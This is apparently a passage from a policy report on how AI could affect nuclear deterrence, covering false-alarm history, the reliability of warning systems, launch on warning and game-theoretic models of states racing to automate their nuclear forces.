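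A large gap in AI capability between rivals is harder to assess. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a disarming strike would require the attacker to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy every submarine within minutes and destroy the mobile launchers, all at the same time. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment stressed in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the side hiding its weapons can respond with decoys, camouflage, tunnels and attacks on satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a state with a large technological lead could perhaps carry out such a strike, but never with enough certainty to justify starting one.

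That conclusion is less reassuring in a crisis, when a state that holds back may be struck first. A 60 percent chance of sinking all ten submarines is a terrible gamble for a state that expects no attack, but striking becomes the better choice once the state puts the chance of an attack above 40 percent. So tracking technology can make crises less stable long before it is good enough to tempt a state to strike in peacetime. It can have this effect even if the rival isn't sure that the technology works, because the rival need only fear that its opponent thinks so.

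### How much to believe an alarm

A state's belief that an attack is coming depends partly on its warning system. Suppose that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

| Chance of an attack on a given day (p) | Chance that an alarm is real |
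|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

In 100,000 quiet days there will be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an officer who hears an alarm should assume it is false. In 100 days of extreme crisis there will be about one real attack and only a one in ten chance of a false alarm, so the officer should probably believe the alarm.

False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis because people act on them, even though they are no more frequent and the sensor is equally reliable in both cases. With the thresholds above, a state that needs to be 30 percent sure of an attack would fire on an alarm if, before the alarm, it put the daily chance of attack at about 1 in 2,300 or higher, while a state that needs to be 80 percent sure would fire if it put that chance at about 1 in 250 or higher.

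No one can measure p, which may be the procedure's biggest weakness. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 but frightened leaders put it at 1 in 100, they will treat an alarm that is almost certainly false as almost certainly real. Better sensors can't correct this, because p comes from a judgement about the rival's intentions.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose leaders put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 100 and then receive an alarm. The chance that the attack is real is now 91 percent, but it falls to 9 percent if another sensor of the same quality detects nothing. But if both sensors feed the same faulty computer, the second adds nothing.

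Warning systems also bring back the problem of each side's fear increasing the other's, which Schelling had ruled out for perfectly informed rivals. Designers must choose how much evidence to require before the system reports an attack. Requiring less means missing fewer real attacks but raising more false alarms. A state that grows more afraid will rationally require less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and requires less evidence too.

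Both sides would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A deal would be hard to reach because neither side can see the other's instructions for interpreting the evidence. It would be at least as hard with software, where the setting may be a single number in the code. Schelling adds that a technically better system can leave both sides worse off if each uses the improvement to choose a setting that produces more false alarms.

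### False alarms from 1960 to 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway, and its computer reported a mass missile attack. Such radar gave about 15 minutes' warning. Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of the joint air defence command NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack very unlikely.

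The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more convincing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, which sent it to the rest of the command network. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. UPI (2019) describes alarms at several command posts and hundreds of missiles on the screens. Officers doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. When they contacted the radar sites, they learned that no missiles had been detected.

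The alarm nevertheless reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, as saying that the military assistant William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that some 250 missiles were on their way. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980 and gives the number as 2,200. On either date, a president would have had only three to seven minutes after a Soviet launch to order retaliation.

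The best-documented case is from June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs it almost minute by minute. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to show that the line was working. A 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into these messages at random.

A 33-minute incident began at 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines off. But at 2:37 displays at the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles, and later 220, that had supposedly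 already landed. By then every command post thought the data were false, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it occurred again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that bomber crews started their engines a second time, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

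Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers could see direct data from satellites and some radars, which showed no attack, but they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required it. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

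On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Missiles fired from American silos would have taken about half an hour to arrive. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and partly because the system was new and largely untested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

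In 1960 and 1983, people dismissed the alarm using knowledge the warning system did not have. In 1979, such knowledge and a check of independent sensors helped discredit the alarm. In the formula's terms, people started from a low p or found fresh evidence. It is encouraging that Petrov did so even though 1983 was a tense year. Still, his alarm showed a very small attack, which was unusually easy to dismiss, and in an acute crisis the politics might have made an alarm more believable. Four alarms that ended safely are also too few to give a good estimate of the odds. If each had carried a one in three chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about one time in five.

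Sometimes the sensors are right and the danger lies in how people interpret the data. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski about a Soviet launch from the Kurile Islands that March. The launch was real, so a perfect detector would also have reported it. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers convened a threat conference.

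### Launch on warning

A false alarm can start a nuclear war directly only if a state is willing to launch on warning. The first-strike threshold overstates the appeal of launching on warning, because a pre-emptive strike may destroy a rival's missiles before they leave, but a launch on warning can't stop warheads already in flight. It only saves the state's own land-based missiles, and a state with submarines at sea can retaliate without them. In a 1979 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published, Odom similarly argued that American sensors were not good enough to justify a rapid launch, and that the missiles would land on empty Soviet silos.

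The Soviet Union decided in the late 1960s not to depend on launch on warning. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), an alarm would first have led to a conference call among the leadership. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would next have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgement was therefore the first of several checks, and the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably too simple.

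Soviet leaders could wait because they needed only a small part of their forces to survive. One document that Podvig cites assumed that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would be left after an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The leaders also had little choice, because their radars could not detect missiles early enough to give them several minutes to decide. If AI helped a rival track a state's launchers so well that the state expected to lose them, or improved the state's own sensors enough to give its leaders those minutes, the state would have more reason to fire on warning.

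Nuclear postures have been moving toward launch on warning. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles, and a 2024 amendment extended this to data about massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks that this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain and that the underlying procedures have probably changed little. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China was also moving toward launch on warning. The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning, although the president directed the military in 1981 not to rely on it for forces that can't be recalled.

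### Whether better sensing buys time

The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that leaders can learn sooner whether an attack is real. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify and remove false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual readings from a sensor. Horowitz adds that the time gained would let leaders think instead of reacting on instinct.

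The historical alarms support part of this. A program that checked for equipment failures would have had a good chance of catching the faulty chip in 1980, and one that compared warning messages with raw sensor data might have exposed the training tape within seconds. Such programs would have helped less with the Kurile launch, where the question was what the Soviet Union intended.

The counterargument is that a rival or the state's own planners may use the saved time for something else. A rival can move its missiles closer. Planners who get a reliable warning five minutes earlier may decide that launch on warning has become practical. Horowitz himself notes that fear of fast conventional war could push states toward launch on warning and toward delegating launch authority in advance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect that AI could force dangerously short response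 times even if it leaves second-strike forces intact.

Each side of this dispute may be right about a different kind of state. Suppose AI cuts false alarms from one every 1,000 days to one every 10,000, so the chance of a false alarm during a two-week crisis falls from about 1.4 percent to 0.14 percent. For a state that would fire on any alarm in such a crisis, the risk of accidental war falls tenfold. A state that always waits for explosions ran no such risk before, but if it starts firing on warning because it trusts the better sensor, its risk rises from zero to 0.14 percent. The improvement is therefore most valuable to states that already depend on quick warning and most dangerous to those that have been willing to wait.

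The June 1980 false alarm is another reason to doubt how much extra time and better information help. NORAD had the right answer within three minutes, but the alert continued for half an hour because nobody had a procedure for deciding that the screen was wrong. Horowitz expects people to rely on AI too much at first (automation bias), and thinks that after some accidents they may ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

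### Algorithms that react to each other

Two warning systems may each work as designed and still produce a crisis together. The usual comparison is with the flash crash in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. American regulators found that a large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4 billion in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share prices fell by several percent in minutes. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour.

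Alert systems could form a similar loop. Suppose that an error leads A's software to raise its alert by one step, and that each side's software then responds with k steps for every step the other takes. If k is 0.5, A ends up about 1.3 steps higher and the process dies out. If k is 0.9, A ends up about five steps higher. If k is 1 or more, the alerts keep rising until someone intervenes. Schelling's model of adjusting warning systems is similarly stable only if the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, come to less than 1. Speed doesn't change k, but it increases the number of rounds that pass before a person notices. If each round takes hours, leaders have time to telephone each other, but if it takes seconds, they may find both arsenals on full alert before they know why.

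A nuclear flash crash is less likely than a financial one because trading programs had the authority to trade, whereas a nuclear alert still passes through people, and crews need time to reach their aircraft. But the market had safeguards that nuclear rivals lack. A single exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, and officials cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards. Rival states have no common authority that can pause both their forces, and no one can recall a missile after launch.

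*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is sceptical of "flash wars". In 2023 the think tank ran crisis games with 29 national security professionals, all of whom faced the same nuclear-armed rival. Some knew how far the rival had adopted AI and others didn't. Knowing this made no statistically significant difference to the strategies they chose in the first round, and most combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures. Some players thought that a system trained on past crises would be slow to predict war, because war is rare. In terms of the alarm formula, such a system would have learned a low p, making it less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack but also slower to recognise a real one. Engineers who feared a surprise attack could set p higher. With only 29 players, the games could have missed a moderate effect. They also can't show what happens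 at machine speed, because people chose every response and had time to discuss it.

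## Theory: why states automate when they fear falling behind

The players in the CSIS games managed a crisis with forces someone else had chosen. Governments decide whether to automate their forces years before a crisis, often without knowing what their rivals are building. A government that sees little benefit in automation may still want it, for fear of being the only one without it.

### The choice to automate

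Suppose that two states each choose whether to automate some part of their nuclear forces. A state that automates alone gains v, and the state it leaves behind loses w. Each automated system also costs both states c, because an accident in either system could start a war that harms both. If a system has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that would cost each state 100, c is 1. When both automate, neither has an advantage, but each lives with the accident risk of two systems. (This game and its numbers, like the worked examples below, are illustrations made for this report.)

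| | Restrain | Automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0, 0 | −w − c, v − c |
| **Automate** | v − c, −w − c | −2c, −2c |

If the rival does not automate, a state should automate when v is larger than c. If the rival does automate, the state faces the risk from the rival's system whether or not it automates too, so it should automate when w is larger than c. Setting c to 1 gives three main cases.

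| Case | v | w | Automating alone | Left behind | Both automate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c above both v and w | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Neither automates |
| c below both | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | Both automate |
| c above v, below w | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | Depends on what each expects |

In the first case restraint is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma: both automate and each loses 2, although they could have had 0. The third is an assurance game. Neither state wants the lead, but neither is willing to be left behind. (If c is below v but above w, the game is chicken.)

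What a state does in the assurance game depends on p, which here stands for the chance that its rival will automate. Restraint is worth −p(w + c) on average, and automating is worth (1 − p)(v − c) − 2pc. Automating is the better choice when p is above the tipping belief

p* = (c − v)/(w − v).

With v = 0, c = 1 and w = 2, p* is 50 percent. If w, the loss from being left behind, rises to 10, p* falls to 10 percent, and if w rises to 100, p* falls to 1 percent. So a state that thinks its survival is at stake may automate on a slight suspicion, even if it would gain nothing from a lead.

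The game is a trap only if automation raises the risk of accidental war. Warning software that reduced false alarms could make c negative, and both states would then be right to adopt it.

### When states cannot see each other's motives

A government has to guess its rival's v and w. Suppose each side knows only what kinds of government it might face. Of these, 20 percent would automate whatever their rival did, 20 percent have a tipping belief of 15 percent, 20 percent have one of 35 percent, and 40 percent have one of 50 percent.

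Every government then knows that its rival has at least a 20 percent chance of automating. Governments with a threshold of 15 percent therefore automate too, which raises the chance to 40 percent. The next group then automates, which raises it to 60 percent, and the last group follows. All of them automate, although four out of five would have preferred that nobody did. If only 10 percent were determined to automate, the governments with a threshold of 15 percent could hold back, and the chain need not start.

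Schelling's model of surprise attack had no such chain because both sides could see both thresholds. Jervis points out that in Rousseau's story, a hunter who wants the stag may still leave because he suspects that others in the group distrust each other. If he mentions his suspicion, they become more likely to leave too.

### The security dilemma

Suspicion often begins with measures that nobody meant as a threat. In a security dilemma, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed it to keep shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Similarly, a state might automate its retaliation because it fears a surprise attack, and its rival might expect it to take more risks because it is so sure of retaliating.

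The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't notice it. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as evidence of hostile plans, and so overestimate p.

How much a state fears being left behind depends partly on its position. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it interfered early in its neighbours' affairs. Leaders of the same country can also disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind, and so about w in the game. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters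 thought that a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

A state can also try to reduce its rival's w. Around 1960, according to Jervis, some American analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. The game supports this argument. Suppose v is 0 and c is 1 for both states, but w is 100 for A and only 0.5 for B. B has no reason to automate, whatever A does. If A knows this, it can show restraint too, despite its much greater fear of being left behind. One secure state can therefore be enough to keep both from automating, as long as neither wants the lead.

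This works only if A can tell that B is secure and has held back. Jervis suggests inspections, and splitting a large bargain into small steps so that each side loses little if the other cheats. A rival can count silos by satellite but can't see whether a command post's computers have an automatic mode. A pledge of human control lowers p only as far as the rival believes it. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) argues that AI makes the security dilemma worse because it is opaque and hard to verify, so adversaries may assume the worst about its purpose.

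Jervis thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, since similar software can help a state recognise an attack or choose targets for its own.

### Races that trade safety for speed

The game treats c as fixed, but a government can lower it by testing a system for longer, at the price of deploying it later. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this trade-off for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. With two teams, a maximum skill of 2, and enough enmity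 that each thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the model gives these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own skill | 0% |
| Its own skill only | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

When teams know nothing about their own or each other's skill, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams cut safety to compensate. If teams also know each other's skill, a team with a narrow lead reduces its precautions to the point where its rival could overtake it only by abandoning precautions altogether. For example, a leader ahead by 0.2 keeps its safety at only 0.2.

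In this model, it can be safer for each team to know every team's skill than to know only its own, if teams are less hostile and skill counts for little.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the better performer always wins. Luck also affects the outcome, but it matters less as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A performance lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and 99 percent if it is 10. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Overall, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high.

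A lead in nuclear automation is probably not decisive. A state that deploys warning software a year after its rival hasn't lost for good, so openness between rivals may well help more than it hurts. Uncertainty about a rival can also be dangerous. It helped drive the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

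Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more effect on safety. In a race to automate nuclear forces, the loser also ends up with an automated system, and an accident in that system can start a war as easily as one in the winner's.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, they can wait, deploy a more capable version or deploy a safer one. A state that is far behind gives up. A hostile state that is behind but still capable sacrifices safety for capability, because otherwise it will lose. If the laggard catches up, the danger falls between hostile rivals but rises between less hostile ones.

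In their model, safety research can also backfire, because states are more willing to deploy a safer technology. The automation game has the same feature. If v and w are both 2 and c is 2.1, neither state automates and both get 0. If engineers reduce c to 1.9, both automate and each loses 3.8. Further improvements shrink that loss, but both states would still be better off if the systems were too dangerous to use. Stafford and colleagues are more optimistic about large improvements, because in their model any gain past a certain level of safety reduces the total risk.

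In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explore a possible way out of such a race, in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They find that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. In a nuclear version, the leader might offer methods for catching false alarms to a rival that keeps launch decisions with people, although each side would still have to check that the other was complying.

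### Acting before the gap opens

A state that expects to fall behind its rival has a reason to act while the two are still level. This preventive motive differs from the fear of surprise attack discussed in the previous section, because the state fears what its rival will be able to do later rather than an attack soon.

Rushed deployment is one form of prevention. Suppose that deploying a system today, rather than after another year of testing, raises A's expected loss from accidents by 2 units, and that A would lose 10 units if B deployed first. A should rush if it thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to deploy within the year. B can make the same calculation, and signs that A is hurrying will make B think A is more likely to deploy within the year.

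A state may also attack a rival before a new technology shifts the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state has imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme. In the model, the strong state's estimate of how soon the programme will succeed predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming. Such estimates would be especially poor for automation, because software shows few outward signs of progress and a state could install it quickly.

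A preventive nuclear attack is hard to justify against a rival that can hit back. If A would lose 80 by striking first, as in one of the earlier examples, it would have to expect to lose more than 80 by waiting. A might expect that if it were almost certain that its rival would soon be able to disarm it and would then do so. In most other cases, A would lose less by turning to sabotage, cyberattack or hurried automation.

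Stafford and colleagues add that a state may deploy a risky technology early to stop a more reckless rival from deploying it first. This makes sense if the first to deploy wins and ends the race, but less sense for nuclear automation, because state A's system doesn't prevent state B from activating its own.

Evidence that arms races lead to war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that early studies found a correlation between rapid arming and war, but later work narrowed that finding. A 1997 study by Sample found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not.

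### Which states automate first

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike have the most reason to automate. A state with secure forces, such as the United States, would gain little from responding faster and would take on new accident risks. A state that fears losing its leaders or communications in a first strike may accept those risks. It might automate its early warning to respond faster, deploy uncrewed nuclear vehicles that can stay on patrol longer, let weapons select more of their own targets, or move toward automated launch.

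In the game, such a state has a high w. If c is 1 and v is 0, a state with a w of 1.25 automates only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. A state with a w of 20 automates if it is more than 5 percent sure. The insecure state is therefore likely to automate first, which may lead a more secure rival to automate when it otherwise would not have.

Horowitz and colleagues also mention that a government that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. Because this motive is domestic, reassurance from foreign rivals would do little to weaken it.

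These arguments rest on incentives, and the best-known case, the Soviet Perimeter system, can't establish a general pattern by itself. Insecure states may also lack the money and expertise to automate well. Together with the work of Stafford and colleagues, these arguments suggest that the greatest danger comes from a state insecure enough to want automation and capable enough to build it, but not capable enough to make it safe quickly.

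### Whether rank matters

All of this depends on w being real. If a state can destroy any attacker, its rival's better machines may not matter. Jervis argued in 1978 that secure second-strike forces have much the same effect as a strong advantage for defence. A state can cancel its rival's expensive efforts to gain a first-strike capability by spending far less on protecting its own weapons, so it has no purely military reason to respond quickly.

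The answer depends on what the rival automates. Suppose B builds a dead hand that fires only after nuclear explosions on its territory. If A never planned to attack, it loses only through the risk of an accident, so w is close to 0 and A has no reason to copy the system. If B builds software that can track A's submarines, A may lose its ability to retaliate, and w is very large. But copying B's software wouldn't make A's submarines harder to find.

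A could instead protect its second strike directly with decoys, quieter submarines or backup radio links, lowering its payoff by h. If B has automated, A's payoff is then −h − c, compared with −2c if A automates too. Protection is the better reply when h is less than c. If A can also add this protection soon enough after seeing B automate, it need not automate out of fear.

A secure second strike doesn't remove w altogether, because states also bargain over smaller stakes. Jervis accepted that a state that fails to match a build-up might look irresolute, but he thought this problem manageable, since rivals judge resolve mainly by how much a state cares about the dispute at hand. Leaders may also lose support at home over a supposed lag, as with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

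Matthew Kroenig gives rank more weight in *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity*, a 2022 Atlantic Council paper. Citing his own earlier book, he writes that nuclear superiority is correlated with better outcomes in crises. The correlation is weak evidence that superiority causes those outcomes, because states with more warheads often have larger economies and armies too.

### Whether nuclear states race in practice

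Kroenig nevertheless found little sign that the United States, Russia and China had been reacting to each other's nuclear weapons since the Cold War. The United States was replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers because they were wearing out. It did not try to match Russia's large stock of shorter-range weapons or its nuclear-powered underwater drones. Russia began modernising before the other two started building up. Kroenig also quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, on the Soviet Union: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

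Kroenig gives several reasons why arms races often don't start. Some states don't want parity; France, for example, wanted only enough weapons to deter a Soviet attack. Others can't afford to compete or face internal obstacles, such as the Chinese leadership's reluctance to send nuclear weapons to sea. States also build weapons for domestic reasons or to support their own military plans.

There were exceptions. America's low-yield submarine warhead and proposed nuclear cruise missile were responses to Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia's underwater drones and hypersonic missiles seemed to be responses to American missile defences.

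The hardest case was China, which the Pentagon expected to have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kroenig considered four explanations: protecting the arsenal against an American first strike, adopting a strategy of targeting enemy nuclear forces, shielding an invasion of Taiwan, and gaining superpower status. He doubted the first because the build-up came about 20 years after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and because missiles in fixed silos are easy to target. Neither point is conclusive, since China may have lacked the means to respond sooner, and hundreds of silos would force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads.

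The Atlantic Council study recommends keeping an American strategy that would probably require a larger arsenal, and it concludes that a build-up need not start an arms race. That conclusion suits its funders, which included the US defence department and the arms maker Northrop Grumman. Still, the main facts the study relies on, such as the age of American missiles, are easy to check.

*Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle* (Luchina, 2025) describes an accelerating arms race among the United States, Russia and China. China had about 350 missile silos under construction and, by the Pentagon's estimate, 600 warheads in 2024. Forecasts put its arsenal at 1,500 warheads by 2035. In 2023 an American congressional commission proposed building up strategic forces to contain Russia and China at the same time. The United States sent medium-range missiles to the Philippines in 2024, and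 Russia ended its moratorium on deploying missiles of similar range in August 2025.

These events look more like action and reaction than those Kroenig studied. But Beijing has explained little, so Luchina, who works at a Moscow research institute, infers China's motives from its circumstances. In Luchina's view, China long relied on attackers being unsure they could destroy its whole arsenal, which also left China unsure it could retaliate. Luchina thinks the build-up is meant to remove China's doubt, and that this doesn't require parity with the United States.

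If Luchina is right, China's build-up resembles Russia's response to missile defence, because each country reacted to something that might one day stop its retaliation. By analogy, we would expect states to react strongly to AI that can find submarines and mobile launchers, and less to a rival's automated launch system. The analogy is loose because all these cases involve missiles and warheads, which rivals can count.

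For AI, the evidence is mostly what leaders say. Zatsepina reports that Russian officials describe Western military AI as a threat and stress the need to catch up, which she connects to the Soviet aim of catching up with and overtaking the United States. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In such statements, Russian leaders treat rank as important in itself, even though Russia has a large and varied nuclear arsenal. The statements are weaker evidence about nuclear command, because Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has automated, and officials who want money for a programme have reason to warn that rivals are ahead.

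## Theory: deterrence among three or more nuclear states

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, so a government can trail one rival while leading the rest, which is impossible when only two states compete. Whether trailing that rival frightens the government into automating its deterrent depends on which rivals it fears.

### The automation game with n states

Take the assurance version of the automation game, in which a lead is worth nothing (v = 0), each system's accident risk costs every state 1 (c = 1) and being left behind costs 2 (w = 2). With two states, the tipping belief was 50 percent. Now suppose that there are n states, which choose independently, and that each has a probability p of automating. (This game is an illustration made for this report, as are the other worked examples below, apart from the duels.)

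As before, a state only has to compare the loss of 1 from having its own system with the possible loss of 2 from not having one, so it should automate if the chance of losing 2 is above one half.

If a state suffers when any rival is ahead, its chance of loss is 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that at least one of the others automates. If it suffers only when it is the last without automation, the chance is p^(n−1), because all the others must automate. Setting each expression equal to one half and solving for p gives the tipping beliefs.

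| Number of states | Tipping belief if any rival's lead hurts | Tipping belief if only being last hurts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 8% | 92% |

A larger number of nuclear states makes automation more tempting to a government that fears its most advanced rival, because each extra rival is another that could get ahead. It makes automation less tempting to a government that only wants to avoid last place, because such a government comes last only if every rival gets ahead, and each extra rival is another that might hold back. A state worried about a disarming strike has to fear its most advanced rival, because one navy able to find its submarines is enough to sink them. A state that expects an aggressor to pick the easiest victim may be content not to be last.

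These results depend heavily on the assumption that each rival decides independently whether to automate. If the rivals all copied each other, so that either all or none automated, "at least one" and "all" would be the same event, and both thresholds would return to 50 percent.

They also assume that no state sees the others' choices. If choices are visible and any lead hurts the states behind, one state's automation leads the other eight to follow, since each accepts a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 2. Every state then loses 9, whereas the eight would have lost 3 each if none of them had followed. Each system does 9 units of harm in total, of which its owner bears 1.

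Few nuclear states fear all eight others. The United States, Britain and France are allies, and Pakistan is mostly concerned with India. But automation could spread from neighbour to neighbour. In a 2022 Hudson Institute essay, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich suggests a similar chain for warheads, in which China's build-up could lead India to expand its arsenal, and India's expansion could lead Pakistan to do the same.

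### Accident risk across several systems

Suppose that each automated system has a 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a war by mistake. With N independent systems, the chance of at least one such war in thirty years is 1 − 0.999^(30N). That is about 6 percent for two systems, 9 percent for three and 24 percent for nine. To make nine systems as safe as two, engineers would have to cut each system's annual risk by a factor of about 4.5.

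Systems that react to each other add a danger that grows faster than the number of states, because two states make one pair, three make three and nine make 36. Software that is stable against one rival may not be stable against two. In the earlier example of alert software, an error died out if each of two states answered every step by the other with half a step. If three states each answered every step by either of the others with half a step, the alerts would keep rising. Among nine, each response would have to be smaller than one eighth of a step for an error to die out. These figures exaggerate the problem if many pairs ignore each other, as allies presumably would.

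### The three-person duel

The weakest state isn't always in the most danger. Game theorists study this with a duel among three people, sometimes called a truel. Futility Closet (2010) gives a version from David Silverman's puzzle book *Your Move* (1971). Red hits the target one time in three, Black hits two times in three, and Gray never misses. They take turns firing in that order until one is left.

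Red does best by missing on purpose. Black then shoots at Gray, the more dangerous opponent, and if Black misses, Gray shoots Black. Either way one of them dies, and Red gets the first shot at the survivor. Black hits Gray with probability 2/3, after which Red beats Black with probability 3/7. If Black misses, Red has a single shot at Gray, which succeeds with probability 1/3. Red's chance of surviving is therefore

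(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63,

or about 40 percent. Black survives with probability 8/21 (38 percent) and Gray with probability 2/9 (22 percent). If Red aimed at Gray instead, Red's chance would fall to 31 percent, because a hit would give Black the next shot. Aiming at Black would lower it to 26 percent, because a hit would give the next shot to Gray.

Weakness protects Red because nobody shoots at Red while a more dangerous opponent is standing. This result is common. Amengual and Toral (2006) review several kinds of truel in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* and find that the most accurate shooter does not always have the best chance of surviving.

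In Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, three players choose their accuracy one after another before the shooting starts. If the next shooter is always picked at random, the last to choose does best by being slightly less accurate than the weaker of the other two, and wins 5/12 of the time (about 42 percent). If the players fire in turn from least to most accurate, the last to choose does best by being a perfect shot, and also wins about 42 percent of the time. The best accuracy depends on the rules, but in both games a player benefits from seeing the others' choices first.

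The weakest player doesn't always have the advantage, however. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the two better shots tacitly hold their fire until the weakest has to shoot at somebody. The best shot then survives most often. This equilibrium exists only if the two better shots act before the weakest and a full round without shooting ends the game with no prize for anyone.

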